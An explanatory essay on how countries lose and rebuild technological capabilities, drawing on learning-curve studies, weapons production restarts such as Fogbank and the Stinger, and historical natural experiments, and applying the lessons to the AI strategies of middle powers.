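# Rebuilding lost technological capability, and what it implies for the AI strategy of middle powers

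## What it means for a country to lose a technological capability

A technological capability is the ability of a firm or a country to do some technical thing well, such as building submarines, making vaccines, etching computer chips or training a large AI model. Countries lose such abilities fairly often. A factory closes because imports cost less, or a government stops ordering a weapon and the engineers retire. If someone wants the product again, restarting production can be slow and expensive. Economists, historians and government auditors have studied many such cases. Governments now face the same problem with AI. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the strongest AI models, and governments elsewhere have to decide which AI abilities to keep at home and what to pay for them.

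Losing a capability matters mainly if a country cannot always start again at the old cost. In *Restoring American Competitiveness*, Pisano and Shih (2009), both of Harvard Business School, disputed a claim they had heard from American managers who had sent production abroad, that it could always be brought back if the quality or the savings disappointed. Pisano and Shih's reasons depend on what a capability consists of.

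### The parts of a capability

Much of a technological capability is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people carry in practice. The standard study of it in weapons work is MacKenzie and Spinardi's *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They define it as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*), unlike knowledge that anyone can copy from a manual or a computer file. Physicists learned the difference while building the first atomic bomb. Edward Teller recalled that Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, expected so little difficulty with the design that he advised Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory. The laboratory's workforce eventually grew into the thousands, and much of it did engineering work that the physicists had underestimated, MacKenzie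 and Spinardi wrote in The Independent.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded from this that if weapons design stopped and no new generation learned it from the old one, nuclear weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. A later programme would look more like reinvention than copying, although its designers would at least know that nuclear weapons work.

The US government's effort to remake Fogbank, a secret material for the W76 nuclear warhead, was a small test of the idea. The government had closed the plant that made it, and by the time it decided in 2000 to resume production, nearly all institutional knowledge of the process was gone, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*. The experienced staff had retired, and the plant had kept few records. FAS's *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* reports that the weapons laboratories simultaneously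 tried a new plant, small batches at a temporary site and a less hazardous substitute, and that the government ended up with a new $50 million facility. In answers posted by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, the agency in charge described the job as creating a new capability from scratch and called the material it now makes "as good as, if not better than, the original product". Outsiders cannot check that assessment. Still, the episode fits the 1995 prediction well, because the agency recovered Fogbank through something close to reinvention.

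Besides people, a capability needs equipment, suppliers, steady demand for the product, and routines, the settled ways in which a group works together. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats a weapons complex as a network of materials, competencies, meanings and institutions that can unravel. One part can disappear while the others remain, as has happened many times in industry.

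In consumer electronics, the US lost its suppliers first. Amazon designed its Kindle 2 e-reader in California, but Pisano and Shih found that its connectors, moulded case and battery came from China and its display from Taiwan, because the American firms that might have made them had gone. In batteries, the cause was lost demand. Portable electronics drove most of the progress in rechargeable cells, so when American firms left that business, battery research and manufacturing followed the customers to Asia. General Motors bought the lithium-ion battery for its Chevrolet Volt from South Korea.

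The loss of routines is harder to see. Pisano and Shih write that process engineering, the craft of making a production line work, "depends on daily interactions with manufacturing". It therefore fades after the factory leaves, even if the engineers stay. Without it, a firm struggles to develop the next production process, and later the next product. In Pisano and Shih's account of the personal computer industry, American companies outsourced circuit-board assembly to contractors in South Korea, Taiwan and China in the late 1980s. This looked safe because the Americans kept the designs. The contractors then took on assembly of the whole machine, then management of the supply chain, then detailed engineering, until they were designing and making virtually all Windows notebooks.

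Pisano and Shih use the term *industrial commons*, after common grazing land, for the suppliers, skills and training that many firms in a place use and none of them owns. When one large firm outsources, its rivals feel pressure to follow. Experienced people move away and students choose other subjects. Eventually too little work remains to support the toolmakers and material suppliers, who leave as well. No single firm chooses this outcome. Shih later told Harvard Magazine that companies had let capabilities go "because they didn't matter to them individually at the time".

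Losing one industrial activity puts related ones at risk, but does not make their loss certain. Pisano and Shih argue from selected examples and do not count the industries that left without taking others with them. They also accept that a country can grow richer by shedding activities that no longer offer room for innovation. They acknowledge that Apple is an awkward case for their argument, because it sent manufacturing abroad but kept first-rate design in the United States by staying closely involved in choosing components. They doubted that this could last, but Apple has continued to design in California.

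### Never had, lost, or kept small

People often use "rebuilding" both for countries that lost a capability and for countries that never had it. A country that never had it has no retired engineers to call back and no former suppliers to reopen. Germany is close to this position in testing AI models. Its National Security Council decided in June 2026 to create an AI security institute, and *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026) found the government still undecided on many of the questions that will determine what the institute can do. One advantage for a newcomer is that it can copy current practice without first unlearning an old one.

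A country rebuilding a capability it lost starts with remnants of it. When the United States resumed making Fogbank, a nuclear warhead material, it still had the laboratories, the warhead and a committed buyer. Evidence from restarts can mainly show how much such remnants help, and for how long. It would be a mistake to apply those restart costs directly to a country with no remnants.

Other countries keep a capability at a small scale. If they do this on purpose, so that they can expand quickly when they need to, they hold a warm capacity. *Capacity* here means a capability as a state holds it at a given size, such as one test institute or one computing cluster. These countries pay for a warm capacity every year, and they risk the small operation practising the wrong thing. In 2009 the United States still made about 14% of the world's solar cells, but Pisano and Shih no longer counted it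 as a significant producer of panels based on crystalline silicon, the dominant technology.

Losing access to another country's product is different from losing a technological capability. In June 2026, a US directive temporarily cut foreign users off from Anthropic's strongest models (Winter-Levy 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*). Those users lost a service that their own countries had never been able to produce.

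### What counts as rebuilt

The word "rebuilt" covers at least three achievements, and people who disagree about whether rebuilding is hard often have different ones in mind.

The lowest standard for regaining a capability is making a working product again. Fogbank met this standard. Its maker had only one customer, which had no other supplier, so the price hardly mattered.

Producing at a competitive cost is a harder standard, because buyers must choose the product without being subsidized or ordered to. The commons of suppliers and engineers matters most here. In 2009, American firms such as A123Systems were trying to revive battery production at home, and Pisano and Shih expected them to struggle because the suppliers and engineers they needed were in Asia.

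A country is back at the leading edge when it makes what the best producers make now, which is rarely what it was making when it stopped. It can get there without competitive costs if its government is willing to pay for a plant that makes the newest product at twice the market price.

In AI, the gaps between being able to produce the technology again, competing on cost, and reaching the leading edge are unusually large. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, point out that the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance falls so quickly that "a determined state can always build last year's model". Plenty of security work, such as sorting system logs or ranking software patches, does not need the newest model. Competing on cost is harder because Chinese developers publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone with enough computing power can download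 and run. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), these models come close to the frontier at very low marginal cost. A national model therefore has to compete with something nearly free. Woodward and Rogoyski think reaching the leading edge demands spending that compounds every year, plus the tacit knowledge that the top laboratories have accumulated, which money alone does not buy.

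### Middle powers and their AI capacities

The term *middle power* comes from international relations, where scholars have never agreed on a definition (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026). It has a narrower meaning in AI policy. Chatham House applies it to countries that cannot compete with the United States and China in AI but still aim to influence how the technology develops. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies it to places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how others use the models, and its twenty cases include Kenya, Nigeria and Peru. When discussing whether to keep or rebuild a capability, it is more useful to limit the term to states that have substantial means and institutions but do not host a leading AI developer, because states without the means do not have that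 choice.

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable at a given time. Because the frontier moves, lawmakers use a fixed threshold, which a 2025 California law sets at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations in training. Schwab and colleagues use this threshold to determine which countries host a frontier developer. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train and release general-purpose models, but their estimated training compute falls below it. Google DeepMind has its head office in Britain, but an American company owns it.

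*Evaluation* means testing what a model can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes tested how far Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, could get in a simulated break-in to a company network. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. *Compute* is the chips, data centres and power that developers use to train models and that anyone needs to run them after training, which is called *inference*.

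At the end of 2026 middle powers hold these capacities very unevenly. None has a leading developer. Governments outside the United States and China do back models trained from scratch, 21 of them by June according to *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, but CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports that all of them lag far behind the frontier. Middle powers are stronger in evaluation. Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the European Union all take part in the international network of test institutes described in the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), though membership shows only that an institute exists, not how good it is. Most governments put their effort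 into compute, and infrastructure makes up 59% of the 184 state-backed projects in the CNAS index. Even so, countries other than the United States and China have only roughly a tenth to a fifth of the world's AI compute, and most of that runs on American technology. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, while CNAS puts the two countries' share of frontier compute at 90%.

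Middle powers have no frontier developer to lose, but they can lose the teams in Paris, Toronto or Seoul that know how to train a large model, even if it is not among the best. Part of the case for keeping these teams is that, according to Pisano and Shih, knowledge passes between firms mainly when people change jobs, and most people change jobs locally. A country with no one who has trained a model will find it harder to staff anything else that depends on understanding models, including an institute that tests them.

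Evaluation and compute, by contrast, are capabilities a middle power can have and then lose. A test institute can lose its staff to companies that pay more, or lose access to the models it tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) praises the record of Britain's AI Security Institute but warns that it has no legal power to make companies hand over models and relies on their goodwill. A country can also lose compute without deciding to give it up, because chips lose value quickly as faster ones replace them. If a government builds a cluster and then buys nothing more, its chips will be outdated after some years.

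CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries away from the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than owning it. This is a fair challenge to any plan for a national model, but a weaker challenge to having the ability to evaluate models, since a country that quickly adopts foreign models has more reason to test them.

### The kinds of evidence

No one has yet seen a country lose a mature AI capability and rebuild it, so most of the evidence comes from other industries. Different kinds of evidence help answer different questions.

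- Factory records, which track output and labour hours in single plants, can answer how fast skill fades and how much extra a restart costs. They often rest on learning curves, the fall in unit cost as experience builds up. They cover plants, though, and a plant can restart in a country whose suppliers never left.
- Natural experiments come from wars, blockades and subsidies that began and ended for reasons outside the industry. They are the best evidence on whether a temporary push leaves anything lasting behind.
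- Vaccine manufacturing during COVID-19 can answer how quickly production expands when governments want it urgently and will pay.
- Naval shipbuilding has auditors, who compare what a rebuilding programme promised with what it delivered. The state is the only buyer, so these records have little to do with competitive cost.
- Semiconductors put the leading edge to the test, because governments are paying for a return to an industry in which the best producers keep moving.
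- Printing, through trade figures and historical records, can answer what happens over decades after production moves away. Such records are weak on causes.
- Measurements of AI development itself can answer how much of the factory evidence carries over to a field where methods, models and people all move faster than shipyards do.

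## Factory records: how fast production skill fades and what a restart costs

Many of the factory records economists use come from aircraft makers and shipyards, which often log the labour hours spent on each unit.

### The learning curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright observed that the labour needed to build an aeroplane falls as the number already built rises. Economists call this learning by doing, and usually write it as a learning curve:

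L = A · E^θ

L is the labour needed to build one unit, A is the labour the first unit took, and E is the producer's experience, which the standard version measures as the number of units built so far. The exponent θ (theta) is negative and sets how steeply labour falls. Each doubling of experience multiplies labour by 2^θ. If θ is −0.32, 2^θ is about 0.8, so each doubling cuts labour by about 20%, which engineers long treated as the normal rate for aircraft.

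This version has an odd implication. An airliner that Boeing built in the early 1970s counts for as much today as one it built last month, even if everyone who worked on the old one has left. Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), who studied American shipbuilding in the Second World War, therefore changed the definition of experience. In their version, experience shrinks by a factor δ (delta) each month before the new output is added:

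E(this month) = δ · E(last month) + units built last month

If δ is 1, the producer loses no experience and the formula reduces to the standard curve. If δ is 0.96, 4% of the experience disappears every month. This loss is usually called organizational forgetting, but it can happen without any individual forgetting anything, as when skilled people leave and their replacements have to learn the job.

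### The L-1011 airliner

Benkard's *Learning and Forgetting* gives the best-known estimate of δ for aircraft, based on Lockheed's labour records for the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body airliner. Lockheed built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984. Output swung between 4 and 42 planes a year because the airline market was unstable, and these swings make forgetting easier to detect. When output is smooth, as on most military contracts, fast learning with forgetting is hard to distinguish from slower learning without it.

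The standard curve fits the first 112 planes well. Plane 112 took about 226,000 hours, roughly a sixth as many as the first. After that, the hours per plane rose, even though Lockheed kept building more planes. They peaked in 1980, when output was high again, so idle workers kept on the payroll during a slump cannot explain the rise. Benkard also tested whether a 1977 strike, changes in line speed or the prices of materials explained it, and none did.

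Allowing experience to decay removed more than three-quarters of the error left by the standard curve. Benkard's main estimate of δ is 0.96 a month, so 61% of the experience a firm has in January is still there a year later. The estimate of θ is −0.63, and across versions of the model, labour falls by 35 to 40% when experience doubles. This drop is larger than the traditional 20% because a firm that is always losing experience finds it harder to double it.

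Lockheed also lost experience when it changed the product. From 1978 it built a shorter version of the plane, the L-1011-500, in the same plants as the original. Only about 70% of the experience from one version carried over to the other, and the first plane of the new type needed about 25% more labour than another of the old type would have. Benkard regards 70% as an upper limit for what would carry over to a completely different aircraft. This matters for restarts because a country that stops making something for ten years will rarely want exactly the same product again.

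Benkard attributes much of the forgetting to staffing rules. Under the union contract, senior workers could claim better jobs as they came open, and in a layoff they could displace junior workers. Filling one vacancy could move as many as ten people into jobs they had to learn. Some assembly tasks also came up so rarely that workers had little chance to practise them.

### A worked example

If a production line with these numbers stops completely, the share of experience left after n months is δ^n, and labour per unit rises by a factor of (δ^n)^θ.

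| Length of stop | Experience left | Labour per unit, compared with before the stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 61% | 1.4 times |
| 2 years | 38% | 1.9 times |
| 5 years | 9% | 4.7 times |

The five-year row extrapolates beyond the data, because Lockheed never closed the line for a long period. The formula assumes that experience keeps fading at the same rate for as long as the stop lasts.

The extra labour is temporary if orders return. At δ = 0.96, the experience of a line running at a steady rate settles at about 25 months' worth of output, where each month's loss equals each month's production. If the firm closes the line for five years and then reopens it at the old rate, the first unit takes 4.7 times as much labour as before the closure. After a year of production, a unit takes about 1.7 times as much, and after two years about 1.3 times.

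By the same formula, a line that runs at a tenth of its old rate ends up with a tenth of its old experience and needs about 4.3 times as much labour per unit, which is almost as bad as closing it for five years. But the formula counts only skill that comes from volume. It leaves out the benefit of suppliers who stay in business because of the small orders, and of a core of people who can train others.

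### Evidence that forgetting is slower

Benkard's estimate of forgetting was already much lower than earlier ones. Benkard reports that previous studies, of wartime ships and service franchises, put δ, the share of experience retained from one month to the next, between 0.75 and 0.85, which would leave at most about 15% after a year.

*How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (Thompson, 2007) used wartime records from the US National Archives to re-estimate the rate of forgetting at yards that built Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that the United States produced in large numbers during the war. The new rates were far smaller than the old ones and "may well be zero". The records allowed Thompson to control for the mix of vessels each yard was building, which matters because a yard that switches to a more difficult ship uses more hours and so appears to have forgotten something.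 Thompson's earlier article, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, raised a similar problem with estimates of learning. The estimated learning rate changed once Thompson counted investment in equipment, and some of the productivity gain came at the expense of quality.

The size of the new estimates is less clear. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post by kingcnut, quotes a second-hand summary that puts them at 3 to 6% a month, against 15 to 25% in the original study. If the summary is right, Benkard's 4% for airliners falls within Thompson's range.

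Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski (2012), in *Organizational and Individual Learning and Forgetting*, challenged Benkard's result more directly. They studied how the costs of McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 airliner and the L-1011 changed around strikes. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had worked on production costs at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s. During a strike, assembly workers leave, but supervisors and managers stay and fill in on the line. According to Clement (2011), in *Is forgetting a problem?*, costs rose slightly just before and after the strikes, then quickly returned to normal.

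The three economists then built a model of MD-80 costs that included strikes, parts shortages, and airliners grounded for maintenance, whose owners sometimes demanded parts from unfinished planes. These disruptions explained why costs were high while output was rising, without assuming organizational forgetting. For the L-1011, they had no figures on parts shortages and used a substitute measure, so their reinterpretation of Benkard's own case is weaker than their account of the MD-80.

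Strikes are a mild test of whether production skill survives a stop, because they last only weeks or months and the same people return to the same jobs. They are good evidence that a company keeps what it knows through a short stop if its managers stay. We can learn little from them about the effects of the layoffs and reshuffles that Benkard describes at Lockheed, and even less about a line that closes for years.

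*Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment* (Egelman, Epple, Argote and colleagues, 2013), a study by the researchers who started this line of work, found no evidence that knowledge depreciated. It used ten years of weekly data from an American-owned plant making high-technology hardware components in a developing country. Knowledge also passed readily from older generations of the plant's main product to newer ones, though not to its unrelated products. The plant was shipping millions of units, so this is evidence about a busy factory.

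### Why the estimates differ

The literature remains split on how much production skill fades. Egelman and colleagues list six studies that find significant forgetting and two that find little or none, and their own study also finds little or none.

Estimates differ partly because of how forgetting is measured. If a company introduces a new model or runs short of parts while its output is changing, labour hours rise, and a researcher without data on those events will count the increase as forgetting. Better data greatly lowered the estimate for shipbuilding. Benkard's 4% allows for the new model but not directly for parts shortages, so it may be somewhat too high.

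The rest probably comes from real differences between workplaces. Benkard noticed that forgetting had been found in aircraft, ships and service franchises, which are all labour-intensive and have high staff turnover, and where individual workers hold much of the learning. In chemicals or semiconductors, engineers learn mostly by fine-tuning the process, so more of what they learn probably stays in the equipment and its settings when someone quits. This was Benkard's hypothesis, and nobody had tested it at the time.

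Staff turnover is only one cause of organizational forgetting. Brachet and David (2011), in *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting*, used records of ambulance companies and their crews to separate the effect of people leaving from the effect of skills fading in people who stay. They found that a sizeable decay of skill was one cause of the forgetting. An employer who keeps experienced staff but gives them too little of the work may therefore still lose capability.

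The choice of δ matters little for a short stop but a great deal for a long one. If experience shrank by 1% a month instead of 4%, a one-year stop would raise labour per unit by about 8% instead of 36%, and a five-year stop would multiply it by 1.5 instead of 4.7. We can't tell from these studies which rate is right after five years, because none of them followed a producer that had stopped for that long.

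### Production lines that stopped and started again

Some producers have stopped for that long. At the end of the Cold War, the US Department of Defense expected to close many weapons lines and wanted to know what reopening them would involve. *Reconstituting a Production Capability* (Birkler, Large and colleagues, 1993), a study for the research organization RAND, draws on records from 11 aircraft and missile programmes. Seven had stopped and restarted, including the B-1 bomber, the C-5 transport and the U-2 spy plane. For three others, the study had only a contractor's restart proposal, and for the last, only a description of how the company had shut down the line.

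The first unit after a restart needed, on average, about half the production labour of the first unit in the original run, with a range from 29% to 82%. It needed about 40% of the tooling labour and 30% of the engineering labour. The one-time work of setting up the line took about 10% of the original hours, but this figure comes from only two programmes, the C-5 and the S-3 (a naval aircraft), and the S-3 numbers come from proposals.

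The first delivery came one to two years sooner than in the original programme, but still about three years after the contract, roughly the time that suppliers of the slowest components normally take. Birkler and colleagues considered the time saving a conservative estimate because the armed forces already had the mechanics, manuals and spare parts for an aircraft in service.

Restarting at half the labour of the original first unit is much better than starting from nothing, but much worse than the level the line had reached when it stopped. On average, the first restarted unit took about as much production labour as the eleventh unit of the original run. Improvement was then slower, with each doubling of output cutting production labour by about 12%, compared with 20% the first time. According to the companies, much of the early progress in a new programme comes from correcting faulty drawings,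 missing tools and late parts. A restarted programme has fewer of these problems, so it has less to gain by fixing them.

The RAND figures offer a rough check on the forgetting formula. The L-1011 that needed the least labour took a sixth as much as the first one. The formula multiplies that by 4.7 after a five-year stop, which gives 78% of the first plane's labour. This is within RAND's range but well above its average of about half. For a ten-year gap, the formula gives more than three times the first plane's labour, which is absurd, and the restart records contain nothing like it. Birkler and colleagues compared 37 pairs of original and restart curves, leaving out the B-1, which had never reached full production before it stopped. In every pair, the restart began below the original.

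A longer gap also did not measurably raise the recurring labour, the hours that go into each unit, but it did raise the total once the researchers included one-time work. Aircraft companies told them that a producer loses whatever it is going to lose in the first year or two. This suggests that forgetting slows and eventually stops. Drawings and tools probably preserve some of the remaining capability, and the general skill of an aircraft industry that was still building other planes probably preserves the rest. However, the samples are small, and the S-3 proposals came from companies bidding for the work, which had reason to be optimistic.

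The two kinds of evidence agree better for a stop of about a year. The US Army had received 838 AH-1G helicopters when production paused for 13 months. The next 244 cost 23.9% more on average than they would have without the break. Benkard's numbers imply that the first unit after a 13-month stop takes about 40% more labour, and that this excess shrinks as output resumes.

Birkler and colleagues acknowledge that these restarts took place under favourable conditions. They had no information on restarting an item whose original developer and producer were no longer available, and could only speculate about the time and cost. All their cases come from a period when companies could hire trained, or easily trainable, workers. They warned that if a whole industry declined and a generation of skilled workers dispersed, a restart might be less practical than their records suggest. The contractors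 for the C-5 and the S-3 had even continued to make spare parts and do maintenance between the two production runs. For a country that has lost its industrial commons, the RAND averages are close to a best case, and the experience of naval yards after long gaps is a better guide.

### Smart shutdown and warm lines

A producer can prepare for a restart while it is closing the line. Birkler and colleagues call this "smart shutdown" and advise companies to plan as if none of the current workers will be available when the line reopens. With aircraft makers, they listed 40 things worth preserving, from drawings and test procedures to lists of suppliers. They judged 26 of these essential, of which only three were expensive to keep: the fabrication and assembly tools, the master gauges and the one-of-a-kind machine tools.

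They also recommended videos of the assembly work and interviews with key staff, to capture some of the tacit knowledge that drawings leave out. One large aerospace company gave the job to a team of 50 to 75 people for about 18 months. Another 25 people followed the last unit down the line and noted every difference between the written plan and what the workers did. The team also asked all the production workers what they would want to pass on.

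The B-1 bomber is the most striking example of the benefit. Rockwell spent about $10 million of its own money storing the special tools from the first version, which by its own estimate saved around $1 billion when the government ordered the second. But the wider evidence for smart shutdown is thin, because the programmes that restarted had done little to prepare. Companies have little reason to pay for storage without an order in sight, and some preferred to ensure that an old line could never reopen and compete with their new product. Birkler and colleagues therefore wanted the government to pay, but only for weapons it might plausibly need again. In an illustrative screening of 115 major weapons, they found 35 that met this test.

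The alternative is to keep the line in existence. Despite the name, RAND's "warm" line makes nothing. The machines stay in place, at the factory and at critical suppliers, and a few caretakers look after them. This preserves the equipment but none of the skills, so the company still has to recruit and train a workforce.

Low-rate production, the usual form of warm capacity, keeps people and suppliers at work, but it is expensive because it uses a plant designed for much higher output. RAND roughly estimated that closing the line completely was the better choice if the gap was likely to last two years or more. The exceptions were products such as parts for ship reactors, for which training and qualifying a new workforce could take several years. With the normal time to build a warship added, the first delivery might be ten years or more away.

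### The Stinger missile

One of the 35 weapons on RAND's list was the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the Pentagon had not bought one in about 18 years. AFP's *Raytheon will not resume mass production of Stinger missiles until 2023* (2022) reported that the manufacturer had stopped making it before a $340 million order for a foreign customer in summer 2021. After the invasion, the United States sent Ukraine well over a thousand Stingers from its own stocks and wanted to replace them.

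Parts were the first obstacle. Greg Hayes, the head of Raytheon's parent company, told analysts that some components were no longer on the market and that the company would have to redesign some of the electronics in the missile and its seeker head (Janes, 2022). A source told Breaking Defense (2022) that the foreign customer was supplying many of the obsolete parts for its own missiles, and that few of those parts were left. The source added that workers made much of the Stinger by hand, while most of Raytheon's workforce had trained on newer missiles.

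Raytheon still had its Carter-era blueprints for the Stinger missile, but it called retired engineers back to teach its employees how to build it, as Defense One's *Raytheon Calls in Retirees to Help Restart Stinger Missile Production* (2023) reported. The US Army ordered 1,700 Stingers in May 2022 and did not expect delivery until 2026. Wes Kremer, the president of the Raytheon division, said it would take about 30 months for missiles to start coming off the line, mostly to set up the factory and train people, according to TurDef's *Raytheon Asks Retirees Assistance to Restart Stinger Production*.

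Learning curves miss much of this delay. A labour-hours formula does not account for a chip that is no longer sold, and the RAND study left materials out of its cost figures because it had too little data on them. The study did suggest that preparation at shutdown would perhaps help most in purchasing, and it advised checking whether the supplier of every bought-in part was likely to survive.

Production did recover. The Army planned to raise output by half, to 60 missiles a month by 2025, according to Selinger's *Stinger missile production to rise 50% by 2025, US Army says*. dpa-AFX's *RTX's Raytheon Teams Up With European Firms To Boost Stinger Missile Production* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Raytheon was working with European companies, including Diehl Defence, to double production. Raytheon had advantages that a country starting again would often lack. It was still a large missile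 maker, and some of the people who knew the Stinger were alive and willing to help.

The Javelin, an anti-tank missile that Raytheon makes with Lockheed Martin, gives a rough comparison for how much the cold line added to the wait for Stingers, because the Javelin line never closed. According to Inside Defense, a Javelin order could still take two and a half years to deliver. If the Stinger order took nearly four years, most of that was the ordinary lead time for a complicated missile, and the cold line added perhaps a year or more.

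The Javelin also suggests that a production line kept running at a low rate may still be slow to raise output. *The Pentagon Needs a Playbook for Munitions Surge Production* (Loidolt 2026) describes the missile's pre-war production as life support, sustained by combined American and foreign orders, and finds that output stalled after 2022 much as the Stinger's did. Lockheed Martin's *Innovating for Excellence* (2025) puts capacity at 2,400 Javelins a year in mid-2025 and reports a plan to reach 3,960 by late 2026.

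Output of a guided artillery rocket, by contrast, rose by 40% between 2022 and 2024. Loidolt credits large purchases before the war, a new design for part of its propulsion system, and the managers' decision to buy a lifetime supply of circuit chips in advance. The weapons whose output stalled had also received emergency money, so money alone does not explain the difference. This comparison covers a few weapons that differ in many ways, but it suggests that a warm line needs enough orders to keep its suppliers investing, and that one with just enough work to stay open may expand almost as slowly as one that has closed.

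## Natural experiments: what lasts after a war, a blockade or a subsidy ends

Factory records show how much a producer loses when it stops, but not what a whole country would gain from protecting an industry or whether it recovers from losing one. Comparing countries that kept an industry with countries that lost it does not answer these questions either, because industries rarely disappear at random. A country may lose its shipyards because its wages are high or its managers are bad, and rebuilding the yards would not remove those causes. Governments also tend to support industries that were about to grow anyway, which makes the support look more effective than it was.

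Economists therefore look for natural experiments, such as wars, that affected some places more than others. If the places were on similar paths beforehand, the later gap between them is a fair estimate of the effect. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, call the older research on government support for industries largely correlational, and find the newer work more rigorous and, on the whole, more favourable to such support. The newer studies are also narrower. Juhász and colleagues explain that they test whether a policy changed what firms did in a particular setting, not whether it was worth the money.

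### Losing scientists and losing buildings

From 1933 the Nazi government dismissed scientists from German universities, mostly because they were Jewish. Allied bombs later destroyed many of the universities' buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these two shocks to compare the value of people and of physical capital. A department's losses depended on whom it employed and where the bombs fell, and had little to do with whether its research was already in decline.

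Losing 10% of its scientists cut a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much output varies) in the short run, and output stayed lower in the long run. Losing 10% of its physical capital cut output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last. Losing star scientists did by far the most damage, because they attract other successful scientists.

This is one of the few natural experiments on losing a capability rather than gaining one. But it measures how far some departments fell behind others, and a country might do better than its worst-hit departments by moving people around. The two 10% losses also may not cost the same to repair.

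Equipment can matter more than the bombing results suggest. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of explosions, fires and floods at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialized equipment had a substantial and persistent fall in output. This is compatible with the bombing results if a university can pay to rebuild an ordinary building but cannot easily replace an instrument that a team has spent years adapting. RAND similarly advised keeping the special tools when closing aircraft lines, because a later producer would struggle to buy them.

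### French cotton behind the blockade

At the start of the nineteenth century, Britain led the world in mechanized cotton spinning. During the Napoleonic Wars of 1803–15, France tried to shut out British goods. Smugglers got around the blockade by changing their routes, so some regions of the French Empire became much harder for British traders to reach while others stayed fairly exposed. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2018) compares these regions. They had the same government, so the comparison does not depend on why Napoleon chose to block trade.

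The better-protected regions added more mechanized spinning capacity during the wars, and they still had more spinning activity in the long run. In a 2015 draft, Juhász also found that spinning firms there had higher labour productivity, which suggests that protection had done more than keep weak firms alive. These regions also produced more industrial value per head, but only up to the second half of the nineteenth century.

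Juhász's 2014 draft also compares countries. As late as 1850, France and Belgium, which had been inside the blockade, had larger cotton spinning industries than Continental countries that had not been protected from British trade. This is weaker evidence than the regional results, since countries differ in many ways besides their wartime trade. France also kept heavy protection for cotton goods until 1860, so the regional results show that a temporary advantage over other French regions lasted, but not that the industry could have competed with Britain without protection in 1815.

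### Britain's lead in metal ships

In the mid-nineteenth century, North America dominated wooden shipbuilding. When builders moved to metal, the industry shifted to Britain, where iron was cheaper. Hanlon (2020), in *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Input Cost Advantages in Shipbuilding*, found that Britain's price advantage largely disappeared after 1890 but its dominance did not. Britain still built more than three-fifths of the world's new ships in 1913.

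British yards might have been better for reasons unrelated to their early start, so Hanlon compared two groups of North American builders. Atlantic yards faced British competition, while Great Lakes yards did not, partly because large vessels had difficulty passing between the lakes and the ocean. The Atlantic yards had far more trouble switching from wood to metal. Hanlon's 2017 draft, *Dynamic Comparative Advantage in International Shipbuilding*, also reports that government protection and support helped some Atlantic builders survive the end of wooden shipbuilding.

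Hanlon attributes the British lead to the large pools of skilled craft workers Britain had built up. According to his study of census records, *Skilled Immigrants and American Industrialization* (2019), immigrants, mainly from Britain, were important in the early years of the Newport News yard in Virginia, and the yard trained Americans to fill the skilled jobs over time. A producer without a local pool could therefore import its first generation of skilled workers and train the second. Rulers have long known that skilled people can carry an industry abroad. *Industrial policy on the frontier* (Kelly and O'Rourke, 2023) recounts that late medieval Venice threatened its glassblowers with death if they practised their craft overseas.

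A government in a hurry can also try to do without the craft workers. During the First World War the United States built huge new shipyards to assemble standard ships from prefabricated parts. One of them, at Hog Island in Pennsylvania, had 41,000 workers. The newsletter Noahpinion reports that four government yards built as much tonnage between June and December 1918 as the whole world had in an average pre-war year. But the ships cost nearly three times as much as similar British ones.

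The American Civil War of 1861–65 cut off much of the raw cotton that the towns of north-west England depended on. In *Temporary Shocks and Persistent Effects in the Urban System*, Hanlon (2014) compared these towns with other English cities and found a persistent reduction in their population, although the shortage was temporary. Population is only an indirect sign of what happened to the industry's skills, but the result is evidence against the idea that places recover as soon as trade resumes.

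### South Korea and the steel firm POSCO

South Korea's heavy and chemical industry drive of 1973–79 is the best-known modern case. President Park Chung-hee's government directed cheap credit and other help to industries such as steel, shipbuilding and machinery. The economist Nathan Lane compared the targeted industries with the rest of manufacturing before, during and after the drive. The targeted industries grew faster, and their gains outlasted the policy, which the government wound down after Park's assassination in 1979. Industries that bought their products also benefited.

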